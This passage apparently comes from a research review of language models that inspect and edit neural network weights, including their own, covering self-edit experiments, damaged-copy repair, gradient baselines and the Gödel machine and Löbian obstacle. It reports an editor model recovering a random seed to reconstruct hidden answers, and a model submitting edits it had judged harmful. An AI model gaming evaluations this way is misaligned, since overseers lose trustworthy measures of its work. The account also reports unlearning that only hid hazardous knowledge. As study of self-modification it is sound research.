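| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, the earlier release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a fitted translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with an unfitted translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |

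The model explained itself better than a model nearly nine times its size did, which Li and colleagues call privileged access. But the earlier release of Llama, which has different weights, did equally well on both measures. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's success depends on how similar its hidden states are to the target's, and the results for the 70-billion-parameter model support this. Its hidden states have a different width, so it needs an extra layer to translate the target's states into its own. When the researchers fitted that layer in advance to line up the two models, the larger model's score on complete hidden states rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

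So the advantage seems to come from using the same internal code, which a closely related model also uses and an unrelated one can partly learn. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a similar finding from an earlier study of judgments about language, where similarity between models largely explained why they seemed best at reporting on themselves.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports what looks like stronger evidence that models have an advantage in understanding themselves. A model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its later behavior more than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was more capable. But the other models all came from different families, so the comparison cannot show whether the advantage comes from being the same model or just a similar one. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes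 a different test, in which models had to work out the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. They were no better at working out their own temperature than another model's.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models can predict the effects of changes to their internal states, which is closer to what self-modification requires. They replaced part of a model's hidden state with the corresponding part from another prompt, so that a sentence about Paris carried information about Rome, and trained explainer models to predict what the model would then say. After training, Qwen3 8B predicted its own output exactly 64.0% of the time, up from 5.0% without training. A trained Llama predicted Qwen's output exactly 54.1% of the time, so training made a much larger difference than being the same model.

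The correct answers for that training came from outside measurement, through experiments on the target model. The explainer was a retrained copy of the target, which stayed fixed. If the copy replaced the original, its explanations would describe a network slightly different from its own.

### How much people can read in a network

A model that measures itself with tools can borrow whatever methods people have for reading networks, so it matters how good those methods are. Until recently most researchers thought that the individual neurons of a language model were close to unreadable. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP block. The MLP's contribution to the hidden state is a sum over its neurons:

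h ← h + m₁(h) · w₁ + m₂(h) · w₂ + …

Each neuron i computes a single number, mᵢ(h), multiplies its fixed list of weights, wᵢ, by that number, and adds the result. If people can say what neuron i does, they have in effect labeled part of the weight file.

Many neurons were hard to interpret because they seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that when a network has too few neurons for each concept to have its own, unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore trained second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

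In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argues that the field misread this evidence. According to Cammarata, the later layers of that early image model looked incoherent because of architectural problems and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that people can concisely describe what a language model's neurons do and use those descriptions to predict when the neurons will fire. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found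 that a model's computations can be described as compactly with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders.

Work at Anthropic suggests the same. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the hidden state. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest that it has two functions, but its output is the same in both cases.

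Being able to interpret individual neurons isn't enough to understand a network, however. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes both the title and the optimism of Cammarata's essay, which estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. The post measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token for their predictions to stay almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many per token. Someone who could label every neuron would still have to explain how very large numbers of them work together on each token.

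In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. The main reasons were practical, such as the need to investigate harmful behavior in current models, so the change doesn't mean the team thinks full understanding is impossible. Still, a leading team is no longer putting most of its effort into the kind of complete account that a seed AI was supposed to have of itself.

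AI models already do some of the work of interpreting neural networks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked out neurons in open models from descriptions of what they respond to and what they add. The chosen neurons could steer a model's behavior about as well as methods trained for that purpose. Claude was studying other networks, but the method would be the same if it were given its own weights.

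### The self-knowledge that an edit needs

Suppose a model tries to improve its addition by editing its weights. If it relied on its own description of carrying the 1, it would look for a step that may not exist. The ability to notice injected concepts wouldn't help either, because nothing unusual happens when it adds. It needs to know which weights produce the sum's rough size and which produce its last digit, what else those weights are used for, and how changing them would affect its answers.

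Noticing an injection belongs at the bottom of Yudkowsky's scale, which runs from registering a thing to designing it. The trained Qwen model that predicted the effects of changes to its own hidden states reached the second level, for one narrow kind of change. But those changes lasted for a single run on a single prompt. A weight edit affects every later prompt, so the model would have to predict effects on tasks that it isn't processing at the time.

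The most promising way for a model to learn about its own workings is to experiment on a copy of itself. It could switch off groups of neurons in turn and compare the effects on a thousand additions and a thousand unrelated questions. It can also record the copy's hidden states and use them to work out an edit, as some models have begun to do. Introspection could at best suggest where to look first, which would save time in a large network, but the model would still have to check the suggestion by experiment.

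Test results can mislead about what an edit to a model has done. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and judge the attempt by whether the model then fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models treated this way and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

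## Language models that edit weights directly

In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a language model could rewrite another network's weights without training it. Within weeks other groups had repeated the work, criticised it and asked whether a model could rewrite its own weights in the same way.

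The editor in the MIT experiments was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the computer game Breakout. It did this in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517, while one with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of conventional training. Astra could also tell from a small network's weights which game it played. It could not tell which of two language models was more sycophantic from their weights alone, but it could when it had access to their attention patterns. *WeightBench* (2026) notes that Astra had only raw weights in some of these experiments, and code and a limited number of test runs in others, so they do not all measure the same skill.

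### A frontier model edits a much smaller one

The experiment closest to self-modification used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that reasons at length before it answers. It often repeats itself while reasoning until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, it scored 7.9%, and 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra could read and change Qwen's weights in a Python session and run the model up to 50 times, but it could not use gradients. It changed 131,072 weights, about 0.015% of the total. The score rose to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%.

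Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edited weights with the originals to see what Astra had done. The changes are all in the MLP blocks of two layers, 15 and 19. In each layer Astra chose 64 neurons and altered the list of 1,024 weights through which each of them writes into the hidden state (2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072). If W is the matrix with those 64 lists as its columns, the new matrix is

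W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Here u is a direction in the hidden state, written as a list of 1,024 numbers and scaled to length one. The product uᵀW gives the amount that each neuron writes along u. For a single neuron with the list w, the edit works out as

w′ = w − 6(u·w)u
u·w′ = u·w − 6(u·w) = −5(u·w)

because u·u = 1. A neuron that used to add 0.1 along u now subtracts 0.5, and whatever it writes at right angles to u stays the same. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Just 1,024 + 64 numbers determine all 65,536 changes in a layer.

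According to Syed, the chosen neurons write 40 to 56% more along u when the model is looping than when it is on its way to finishing. The edit therefore reverses a signal associated with looping, and its effect is largest when that signal is strongest.

Astra is far more capable than the model it repaired. Takehi and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether a model could edit itself.

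### How a model edits itself

Fan and colleagues studied that question with the four sizes of Qwen3.5. Each session begins with a message telling the model that the weights it is about to edit are its own. The model also receives a starting diagnosis containing its graded answers to 256 practice math problems, the share of answers that ran out of tokens, and the share of finished answers that were right.

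The model then takes one action per turn. It can run Python code up to 200 times to read or replace almost any of its weights. It can also request up to 20 runs of the network, each of which can produce up to 512 answers to practice problems or return hidden states for texts it chooses. The model doing the editing keeps its original weights throughout, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning.

To keep the model from training, the Python session blocks code that computes gradients, uses an optimiser, loads a model or connects to the internet. It also blocks changes to the table of token vectors or the output layer, and changes that only multiply a whole matrix by one number, which would act like a change to the sampling temperature.

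A model's answers vary from run to run, so an edit can look good by luck. To reduce this problem, the model can request a paired test, in which the unedited and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Let g be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. If each version answers problem i n times, the gain on that problem is

dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ with the edit − gᵢⱼ without it)

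The estimated gain d̄ is the average of dᵢ over all m problems, and its standard error is

SE = √[ Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

Testing both versions on the same problems helps because a hard problem is hard for both, so its difficulty cancels out. But small tests are still noisy. When the 27B model tested one edit on 20, 30 and 39 problems, it measured gains of 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 percentage points.

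### What the four sizes did

Fan and colleagues gave each model size one complete session on its own weights, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The 27B model had another session with a limit of 4,096, because its tests at the higher limit were very slow. Each model also had one session on a deliberately damaged copy of itself.

| Model | Result of editing its own weights | Damaged copy after the model's repair | Same model undamaged |
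|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | No edit | No edit | 9.0% |
| 4B | Solved nothing in its own tests, so it withdrew the edit | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| 9B | Fell from 47.5% to 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| 27B | Withdrew its edit in one session, rose from 57.2% to 58.3% in the other | 33.0% | 58.5% |

The 2B model made almost no progress. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, it never issued a request to run itself, and its output described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

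The 4B model correctly identified that its answers were running out of tokens, but its edits were guesses, such as adding random noise to its weights. In each of its 17 paired tests, the unedited version solved 40 to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model kept adding changes anyway and withdrew them only at the end of the session.

The 9B model also added noise. It tested its edits only on problems it was already getting wrong, so the tests could not reveal a drop in accuracy. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. On every problem, the edited model wrote garbled text until it reached the token limit.

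In its first session, before changing any weights, the 27B model examined one of its answers that kept repeating the same four sentences, and found that its hidden states returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens. It estimated a direction associated with the loop and removed half of that direction's component from ten weight matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked but not on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it.

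In its second session, it looked for a direction that separates answers that finish from answers that run out of tokens. It first edited layers 56 and 48, because the difference was largest in the late layers, but the model did worse in most of its tests. It then moved to layer 8, estimated the direction from 20 answers of each kind, and removed 5% of it. The formula is the same as in Astra's edit, with 0.05 in place of 6. On 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, 289 answers were right only with the edit and 247 only without it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small.

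The model sizes are less directly comparable than they appear in the table, because only the 27B model had a session with the lower token limit. At the limit that all four sizes shared, none improved its own weights, and only the 27B model recognised from a few tests that its edit had failed.

All the models also had considerable help: a diagnosis showing that they were losing most of their marks on unfinished answers, instructions to find the components behind the failure and test changes at several strengths, and a ready-made function for removing a direction from a matrix. This help doesn't explain why the larger model did better, because the smaller ones had it too, but it does mean that the 27B model didn't have to devise the approach by itself.

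### The sessions that gained up to 6.6 points

Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure for the 27B model. They set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not see. Their software tested each proposed edit on 256 of these, and the model used the result to decide whether to submit or withdraw the edit. The model could also test up to four edits side by side.

The paper reports the first eight sessions under these rules. In three, no edit passed the model's own tests. In two more, the model withdrew its edit after the check. In the remaining three, it submitted an edit.

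| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on the 490 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2 | Reversed and amplified a measured direction in the last layer | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

Linear attention takes less compute than standard attention. It keeps a running summary of the text, which fades as new tokens arrive. According to the model's own explanation, raising the time-step bias makes the summary fade faster, so its reasoning gets stuck less often. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points on the same problems, so most of the gain probably came from answers that the model now finished.

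This edit applies the same shift to every layer of a certain type. The model did not need to locate the source of its loops to find the edit, and a person could have found it by trying a few values of one setting.

The gains over the eight sessions did not build on one another, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use only rose, which is true for the order in which they ran the sessions. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. The check could not have prevented this drop, because it compared each edit only with the original model. It also gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score, though one turned out far better than the other.

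The model submitted nothing in two more sessions, which are described in the appendices and were run under an earlier version of these rules. In all, the 27B model completed twelve sessions on its own weights, submitted an edit in four, and improved significantly in three of those. None of the four edits made it worse. This is not a reliable way to improve a model, but the 27B model did much better than the smaller models.

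### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit to an undamaged model fails, it is hard to tell whether the model edited badly or whether no edit could have helped. Fan and colleagues therefore planted a fault that they knew an edit could remove. In a copy of each model, they overwrote eight neighbouring rows of one MLP output matrix, about halfway through the network, with random noise. The noise was spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's normal weights. In the 27B model, this changed 139,264 weights in layer 30, and the copy could no longer solve any problems.

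The undamaged model did the editing, but it read and tested only the damaged copy. It had no information about the damage except that some values were corrupt, as they might be after a memory fault.

The 27B model began by reading the copy's hidden states. Typical values grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last, so it guessed that the fault lay in the earliest layers. It edited those layers, but its tests showed no improvement. It then computed the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in one matrix after another. The ratio was 1,397 in the MLP output matrix of layer 30 and no more than 162.3 in any other matrix.

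The model had no access to the original values, so it had to choose replacements. It first capped large weights at five times the median, which made more answers run out of tokens. When it raised the cap to 15 times the median, the copy began to solve problems again. It also changed some other parameters, but undid that change when the next test came out worse. After a longer test, it submitted the repair.

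On 200 held-out problems the repaired copy scored 33.0%, compared with 0.0% before the repair and 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Across six image benchmarks the copy's score rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

Despite its own finding, the model still treated the damage as widespread and also clipped 19 healthy matrices in the first eleven layers. This unnecessary clipping lowered the copy's score by 22 points. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to layer 30, the copy scored 55.0%. With only the other 19 changes, it solved one problem out of 200.

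None of the new values in the damaged rows matched the original weights. The repair worked because the network still works with eight rows of wrong values if those values are small. When the noise was only 20 times the normal spread, the copy scored 70.8% on a set of easy problems, about the same as the undamaged model's 69.8%. Clipping reduced the largest values in the damaged rows to about ten times the normal spread.

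The fault was also easy to detect with the right measurement. Fan and colleagues tried three noise levels, and only the strongest broke the model. That level made one matrix stand out from all the others by a factor of more than eight, so a short script that ranked the matrices by this ratio would have found the fault. A weakness that a model picked up in training may not show up as an outlier.

The smaller models still missed the fault, which was in layer 15. The 4B model wrongly identified layer 21, the first layer its code printed, as the source. The 9B model's code printed the spread of every MLP output matrix, and one spread was about eight times as large as any other. That was enough to locate the fault, but the model did not comment on it and went on adding noise elsewhere. The comparison is the study's clearest evidence that the ability grows with size, because all four models worked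 under the same limits on a fault that could certainly be fixed. But it rests on one session per size in a single family of models.

### Letting the edited model write the next edit

Zhang and Li came closer to recursive self-improvement, because their edited model wrote the next edit. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a later release. In each generation, the current model studied its own right and wrong answers in eight separate sessions and wrote one edit in each. Zhang and Li tested the eight edits on a fixed set of 500 held-out problems and made the best one permanent if it beat the current model.

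The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points on those problems, and the fifth produced no improvement. On a separate set of 500 test problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The model solved 424 of these problems at least once in four attempts, up from 413.

The total gain was 2.50 points on the problems used for selection and 1.45 on the test problems. Some shrinkage is expected, since picking the best of eight edits favours lucky ones. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for the test result.

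Recursive self-improvement would require the edited models to be better editors than the original, and these gains do not suggest that they were. A fair test would also have had the original model write edits for the changed models, but Zhang and Li did not do this.

### Gradient training as a baseline

Direct weight editing would be less impressive if ordinary training could achieve the same result with equally small changes. Syed tested this on the 0.8-billion-parameter model that Astra had repaired, using 4,096 tokens per answer and slightly different settings from the MIT group's. The unedited model finished only one or two of the 500 MATH-500 answers and scored 15.4%.

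Syed had the model answer practice problems with its long reasoning switched off, and kept 7,111 correct answers as training data. Syed then measured how steeply the error on these answers changed with each weight, and trained only the weights with the steepest slopes.

Training 140 weights raised the score to 39.0%, training 1,398 raised it to 42.9%, and training 139,750 raised it to 45.5%. The training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and as few as 50 examples were enough.

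Syed also trained weights at random positions. With 1,398 random weights the score was only 16.3%, but with 139,750 it was 43.4%. When gradient descent can adjust about as many weights as Astra changed, their positions hardly matter. Many different changes can therefore stop this model's loops, so stopping them is weak evidence that an editor has found the cause. The result doesn't show that Astra could have picked its neurons at random, because gradient descent chose the new values in Syed's runs.

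Syed's edits mostly let the model finish answers that it could already work out, rather than teaching it much mathematics. The unedited model already scores 41.0% with its long reasoning switched off.

Syed traced part of the effect to a simple mechanism. Many networks have biases, which are constants that a layer adds whatever its input, but the layers of Qwen3.5 that Syed studied have none. However, a few of the values inside its first three layers barely change from one token to the next. If such a value has the average μ, and training changes the weights attached to it by Δ, the layer adds almost exactly

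b = μΔ

at every token. Gradient descent had in effect built a bias out of a value that was already nearly constant. To check this, Syed trained only the weights attached to four of these values, then took the original model and simply added the three constant vectors that the theory predicts. On the first 96 problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8%, the trained model 42.7% and the original 11.5%.

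Astra's edit differs in that the amount it adds depends on the text. It also needs a higher token limit. With 4,096 tokens under the MIT group's settings, it scores 6.7% and Syed's 1,398-weight edit scores 39.5%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scores higher. The overall score is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right, and the table shows how this explains the reversal.

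| Edit, with up to 32,768 tokens | Answers that finish | Finished answers that are right | Overall score | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Gradient training of 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra's plus gradient training of 139,750 weights at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

Gradient training makes the model stop thinking early, sometimes too early. With Astra's edit, the model still thinks for a long time but more often reaches the right answer. The two together do better than either alone, so Astra found an improvement that Syed's training had not. The 62.2% score may be slightly too high, because Syed chose half strength from three settings by their scores on the same 500 problems. The weaker of the other two settings still scored 59.8%.

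Fan and colleagues compared the 27B model's edits with no edit, but not with gradient training or random changes of the same size. Their best edit also led to more finished answers, so the same question applies to it.

### Repairing models that read images

Loops are a problem on image questions too. *Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a further study from the same group, used GPT-6 Astra to repair the 0.8-billion and 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, which can take images as input. Astra could look at the images the models had failed on and at maps of where the models' attention fell. Several copies of Astra worked independently. The researchers' software then tested their edits on 1,000 questions that no copy had seen and chose one of the edits.

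Astra's results depended heavily on how the researchers set the task. Copies of Astra that were told only to raise accuracy, with no diagnosis, mostly submitted no edit. This is partly because a useful edit may raise accuracy by a few points, which is about the margin of error of the tests an editor can practically run. The same edit reduces the number of loops by far more, so when the researchers told Astra how the model was failing and asked it to reduce that failure, it could measure whether its edits worked.

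The final edits removed most of the loops on all six image benchmarks, and both models became significantly more accurate. The highest scores came from combining a new edit with an existing fix. The smaller model's average accuracy was 48.2% unedited, 55.0% with the MIT group's edit, and 56.1% with a further edit. The larger model's was 65.2% unedited and 71.3% with a simple rule that cut off the reasoning near the token limit and asked for an answer. Adding a frontier model's edit to the weights raised it to 72.3%, about one point more than the rule achieved alone.

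### Writing a new task into a model

Stopping a loop lets a model use abilities it already has. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked whether an editor could make a model perform a task that it did not perform before. They gave the editor 16 examples of a task, and it had to change the weights of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model so that the model would do the task with no examples in its prompt. The six tasks included giving a word's opposite, translating into French and doing simple arithmetic.

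The unedited model scores 0.3% on average without examples and 89.3% with the 16 examples in its prompt. The editors, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged between 80.5% and 92.6% across all runs, including those they left unfinished. Four kinds of gradient training on the same examples averaged between 86.5% and 88.2%.

The editing models had an advantage, because they had information about the tasks and often wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples, Gemini averaged 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, a little below gradient training.

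Examples in a prompt shift a model's hidden state in a consistent direction, which researchers call a task vector. Most editors measured this direction and wrote it into a few neurons, which they set to respond to the format of the prompt. Most of these editors referred to the research on task vectors without being told about it. Frontier models are good editors partly because their training data includes published research on networks like the ones they edit.

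The editors could also try something else when the standard construction failed. Skianis and Likas wrote scripts that carried out the same construction automatically. The scripts came close to the editors on opposites and capital cities, but scored below 50% on translation and almost zero on arithmetic, which brought their overall average below 60%.

The language models' edits were often narrow. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, the models that Claude Fable 5.1 had edited fell to 13%, while the original model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%. In another condition, Gemini received the test questions without answers and built arithmetic circuits that were right on every unseen number, but one of these edits destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A language model can therefore make an edit that meets its target exactly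 without identifying what else depends on the weights it changes.

### How well the editors understood the networks

The 27B model was poor at predicting what its edits would do, so it understood its own weights only slightly. It predicted that an edit in the late layers would help, because finished and unfinished answers differed most there, but the edit didn't help. In three of its eight later sessions, every edit it tried failed. It did much better than the smaller models because it took measurements, tested its guesses and dropped the bad ones.

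Finding the damaged matrix required even less understanding of the design. The ratio that identified layer 30 as damaged doesn't show what layer 30 does. The model also made 19 needless changes, which shows how little it could tell about which parts were healthy. A seed AI would need to know far more about itself.

Ahmed (2026, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*) warns that an editor may find a useful change "by search rather than by understanding". Ahmed tested reading weights separately from editing them. Claude Opus 5.5 received all the weights of small image classifiers as text, about 125,000 numbers per classifier. It had no tools and could not run the networks.

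Claude was good at local calculations. It correctly worked out from the statistics stored in one network that training had stopped after about three steps. But it tended to rely on memory to interpret what a network did. It recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of animals and vehicles, and correctly saw that the outputs fell into two groups. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but named the classes in their usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs.

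Language models edit weights much better when they have tools. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, repairing or analysing small networks. Astra could write programs and run a network up to 50 times, and it solved 83% of the problems. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer.

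Some of these solutions show an understanding of how a network works. One network of about 20 units contained six counters that repeated at different intervals, and Astra had to say when each of the network's outputs would repeat. The answer could exceed ten trillion steps, far too many to simulate. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods using a theorem from number theory. It solved all 20 problems of this kind without running a network.

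Astra had much more trouble with learned weights, which accounted for 241 of its 243 failures. In most of these, the answer depended on how the network behaved on data that Astra could not see. In one task, it had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier of 20 pet breeds so that each new class combined two similar breeds. Astra averaged the two breeds' weights in all ten cases, did not test the result, and failed every time. Averaging is wrong because a photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so the other breed's weights lower the score. After the researchers added a hint that the inputs to that layer are never negative, Astra found a better rule and solved eight of the ten cases.

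Astra's successes also needed careful auditing, because in early versions of some tasks it worked out the random seed that had generated a network's starting weights and used it to reconstruct the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani removed those cases and rebuilt the tasks.

Models are improving quickly at this. GPT-6 Astra solved 13 of 30 problems from the tasks where it had done worst, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29. But all of these networks are tiny compared with the models that analysed them, and a model that edits itself has to understand a network of its own size.

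## Checking a change to oneself by proof or by testing

The language models that edited weights mostly tested each edit on a copy to see whether it helped. The people who imagined a seed AI expected it to understand its own code well enough to determine in advance that a change would be an improvement. In the strictest version of the idea, the system would have to prove this before making the change.

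### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with two pieces of software. One is a problem solver, which may be a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which works from axioms, statements that it takes as given. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the axioms describe:

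- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the machine's own starting code
- the environment, meaning whatever the designer knows about how the world responds to the machine's outputs
- the utility function, which defines success, for instance as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

The axioms are part of the code they describe. Schmidhuber answers the apparent circularity by pointing out that software can include a program that prints all of that software, as a quine does.

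The machine then works as follows.

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording a value just read from memory, so no invalid step can get in.
2. A proof-writing program can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's software.
3. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof has the form

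   u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

   where u is the utility that the machine can expect.
4. If it does, and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. Otherwise the search goes on.

The right-hand side of the inequality is more than the value of the present code, because u also includes the possibility that a machine that does not switch may find a better rewrite later. So the machine switches only when switching now is better than waiting for anything the searcher might still produce. This is Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, and he calls such a rewrite "globally optimal".

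The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function down formally and that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false, and if one misdescribes the environment, the machine may correctly derive that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful and, when time is limited, those it cannot prove useful soon enough.

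The search can take an extremely long time. The searcher gives each proof-writing program w a share P(w) of the running time, and longer programs get smaller shares. If w needs f steps to produce a proof, the whole search needs up to about f/P(w) steps. Theorists treat 1/P(w) as a constant because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. But if w is 50 instructions long and each instruction is one of ten possibilities, the constant is 10⁵⁰. A computer that ran a billion steps per second would need far longer than the age of the universe to run that many steps.

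Some improvements have short proofs. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine, which may clearly be worth the time it takes to make the change. Most changes to an AI system are not like this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. A testing tool designed for one set-up may confuse an agent that works in another, even though an extra tool seems bound to help. Nobody knows how to write a proof that the tool helps, which would require axioms about the tasks users will set and a theorem about how billions of weights will respond to them.

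### Löb's theorem and the trust in a successor

If the new version also acts on proofs, the old version has to trust proofs it has not seen, and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far it can do so.

Löb's theorem concerns any formal system T that includes basic arithmetic. It says that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T already proves P. With □P for "T proves P", this is

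□(□P → P) → □P

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that this is surprising, because it seems harmless for a system to assert that whatever it proves is true. But if T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem T would prove that 0 = 1.

The theorem's proof uses self-reference. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". One can write a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P", using a construction like a quine's.

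1. If T proves L, T can also prove that it does, because it can check the proof. Putting the two together, T proves P. T can follow this argument too, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
2. With the supposition, T therefore proves "if T proves L, then P".
3. That sentence is L, so T has proved L.
4. T can prove that it has proved L, and with step 2 it proves P.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that is about to rewrite its own source code. Before it does so, it needs to be sure that whatever the new version proves will be true. Imagine a program A that takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It could hand over to B, a faster program with the same rule and the same system T. By reading B's code, A can prove that B will take an action X only if T proves that X is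 safe. To conclude that B itself is safe, A also needs

if T proves that X is safe, then X is safe

for every action X that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. A would have to find those proofs itself, and so do B's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building B.

A person who trusts T can see that B is exactly as safe as A. The only problem is that A cannot prove this in T.

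If A reasons in a stronger system than B does, it can approve B. For example, adding to T the axiom that everything T proves is true gives a stronger system, which can certify a successor that uses T but not one that uses the stronger system itself. A program that starts with ten such additions can therefore approve ten generations, each weaker than the one before, and then has to stop. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013, and Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls it by its usual name, the Löbian obstacle.

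### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to restrict the successor. Weaver notes that the first program could let its successor look for proofs but not act on them. The first program would then check each proof itself, which is usually much easier than finding it. For a self-modifying machine, this would mean being unable to change some parts of its own code.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of programs in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. In one, each program trusts the next on a condition that always holds, though no program in the sequence can prove this. As a side effect, the first program wrongly concludes that a standard theory of mathematics contradicts itself. Weaver instead proposes that the system reason about which statements it is entitled to assert, a weaker notion than truth.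 *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and offers two replacements that remain consistent.

Real machines can only search for proofs up to some length, but that limit alone does not remove the problem, because Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

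All these proposals repair the logic, but they leave the axioms about the world uncertain. Hibbard points out that a program based on proof still has to assume probabilities for how its environment behaves, so its theorems about the environment are no more reliable than another program's statistical estimates. A system that acts on good evidence instead of proof therefore loses little real certainty, and it is not limited by Löb's theorem.

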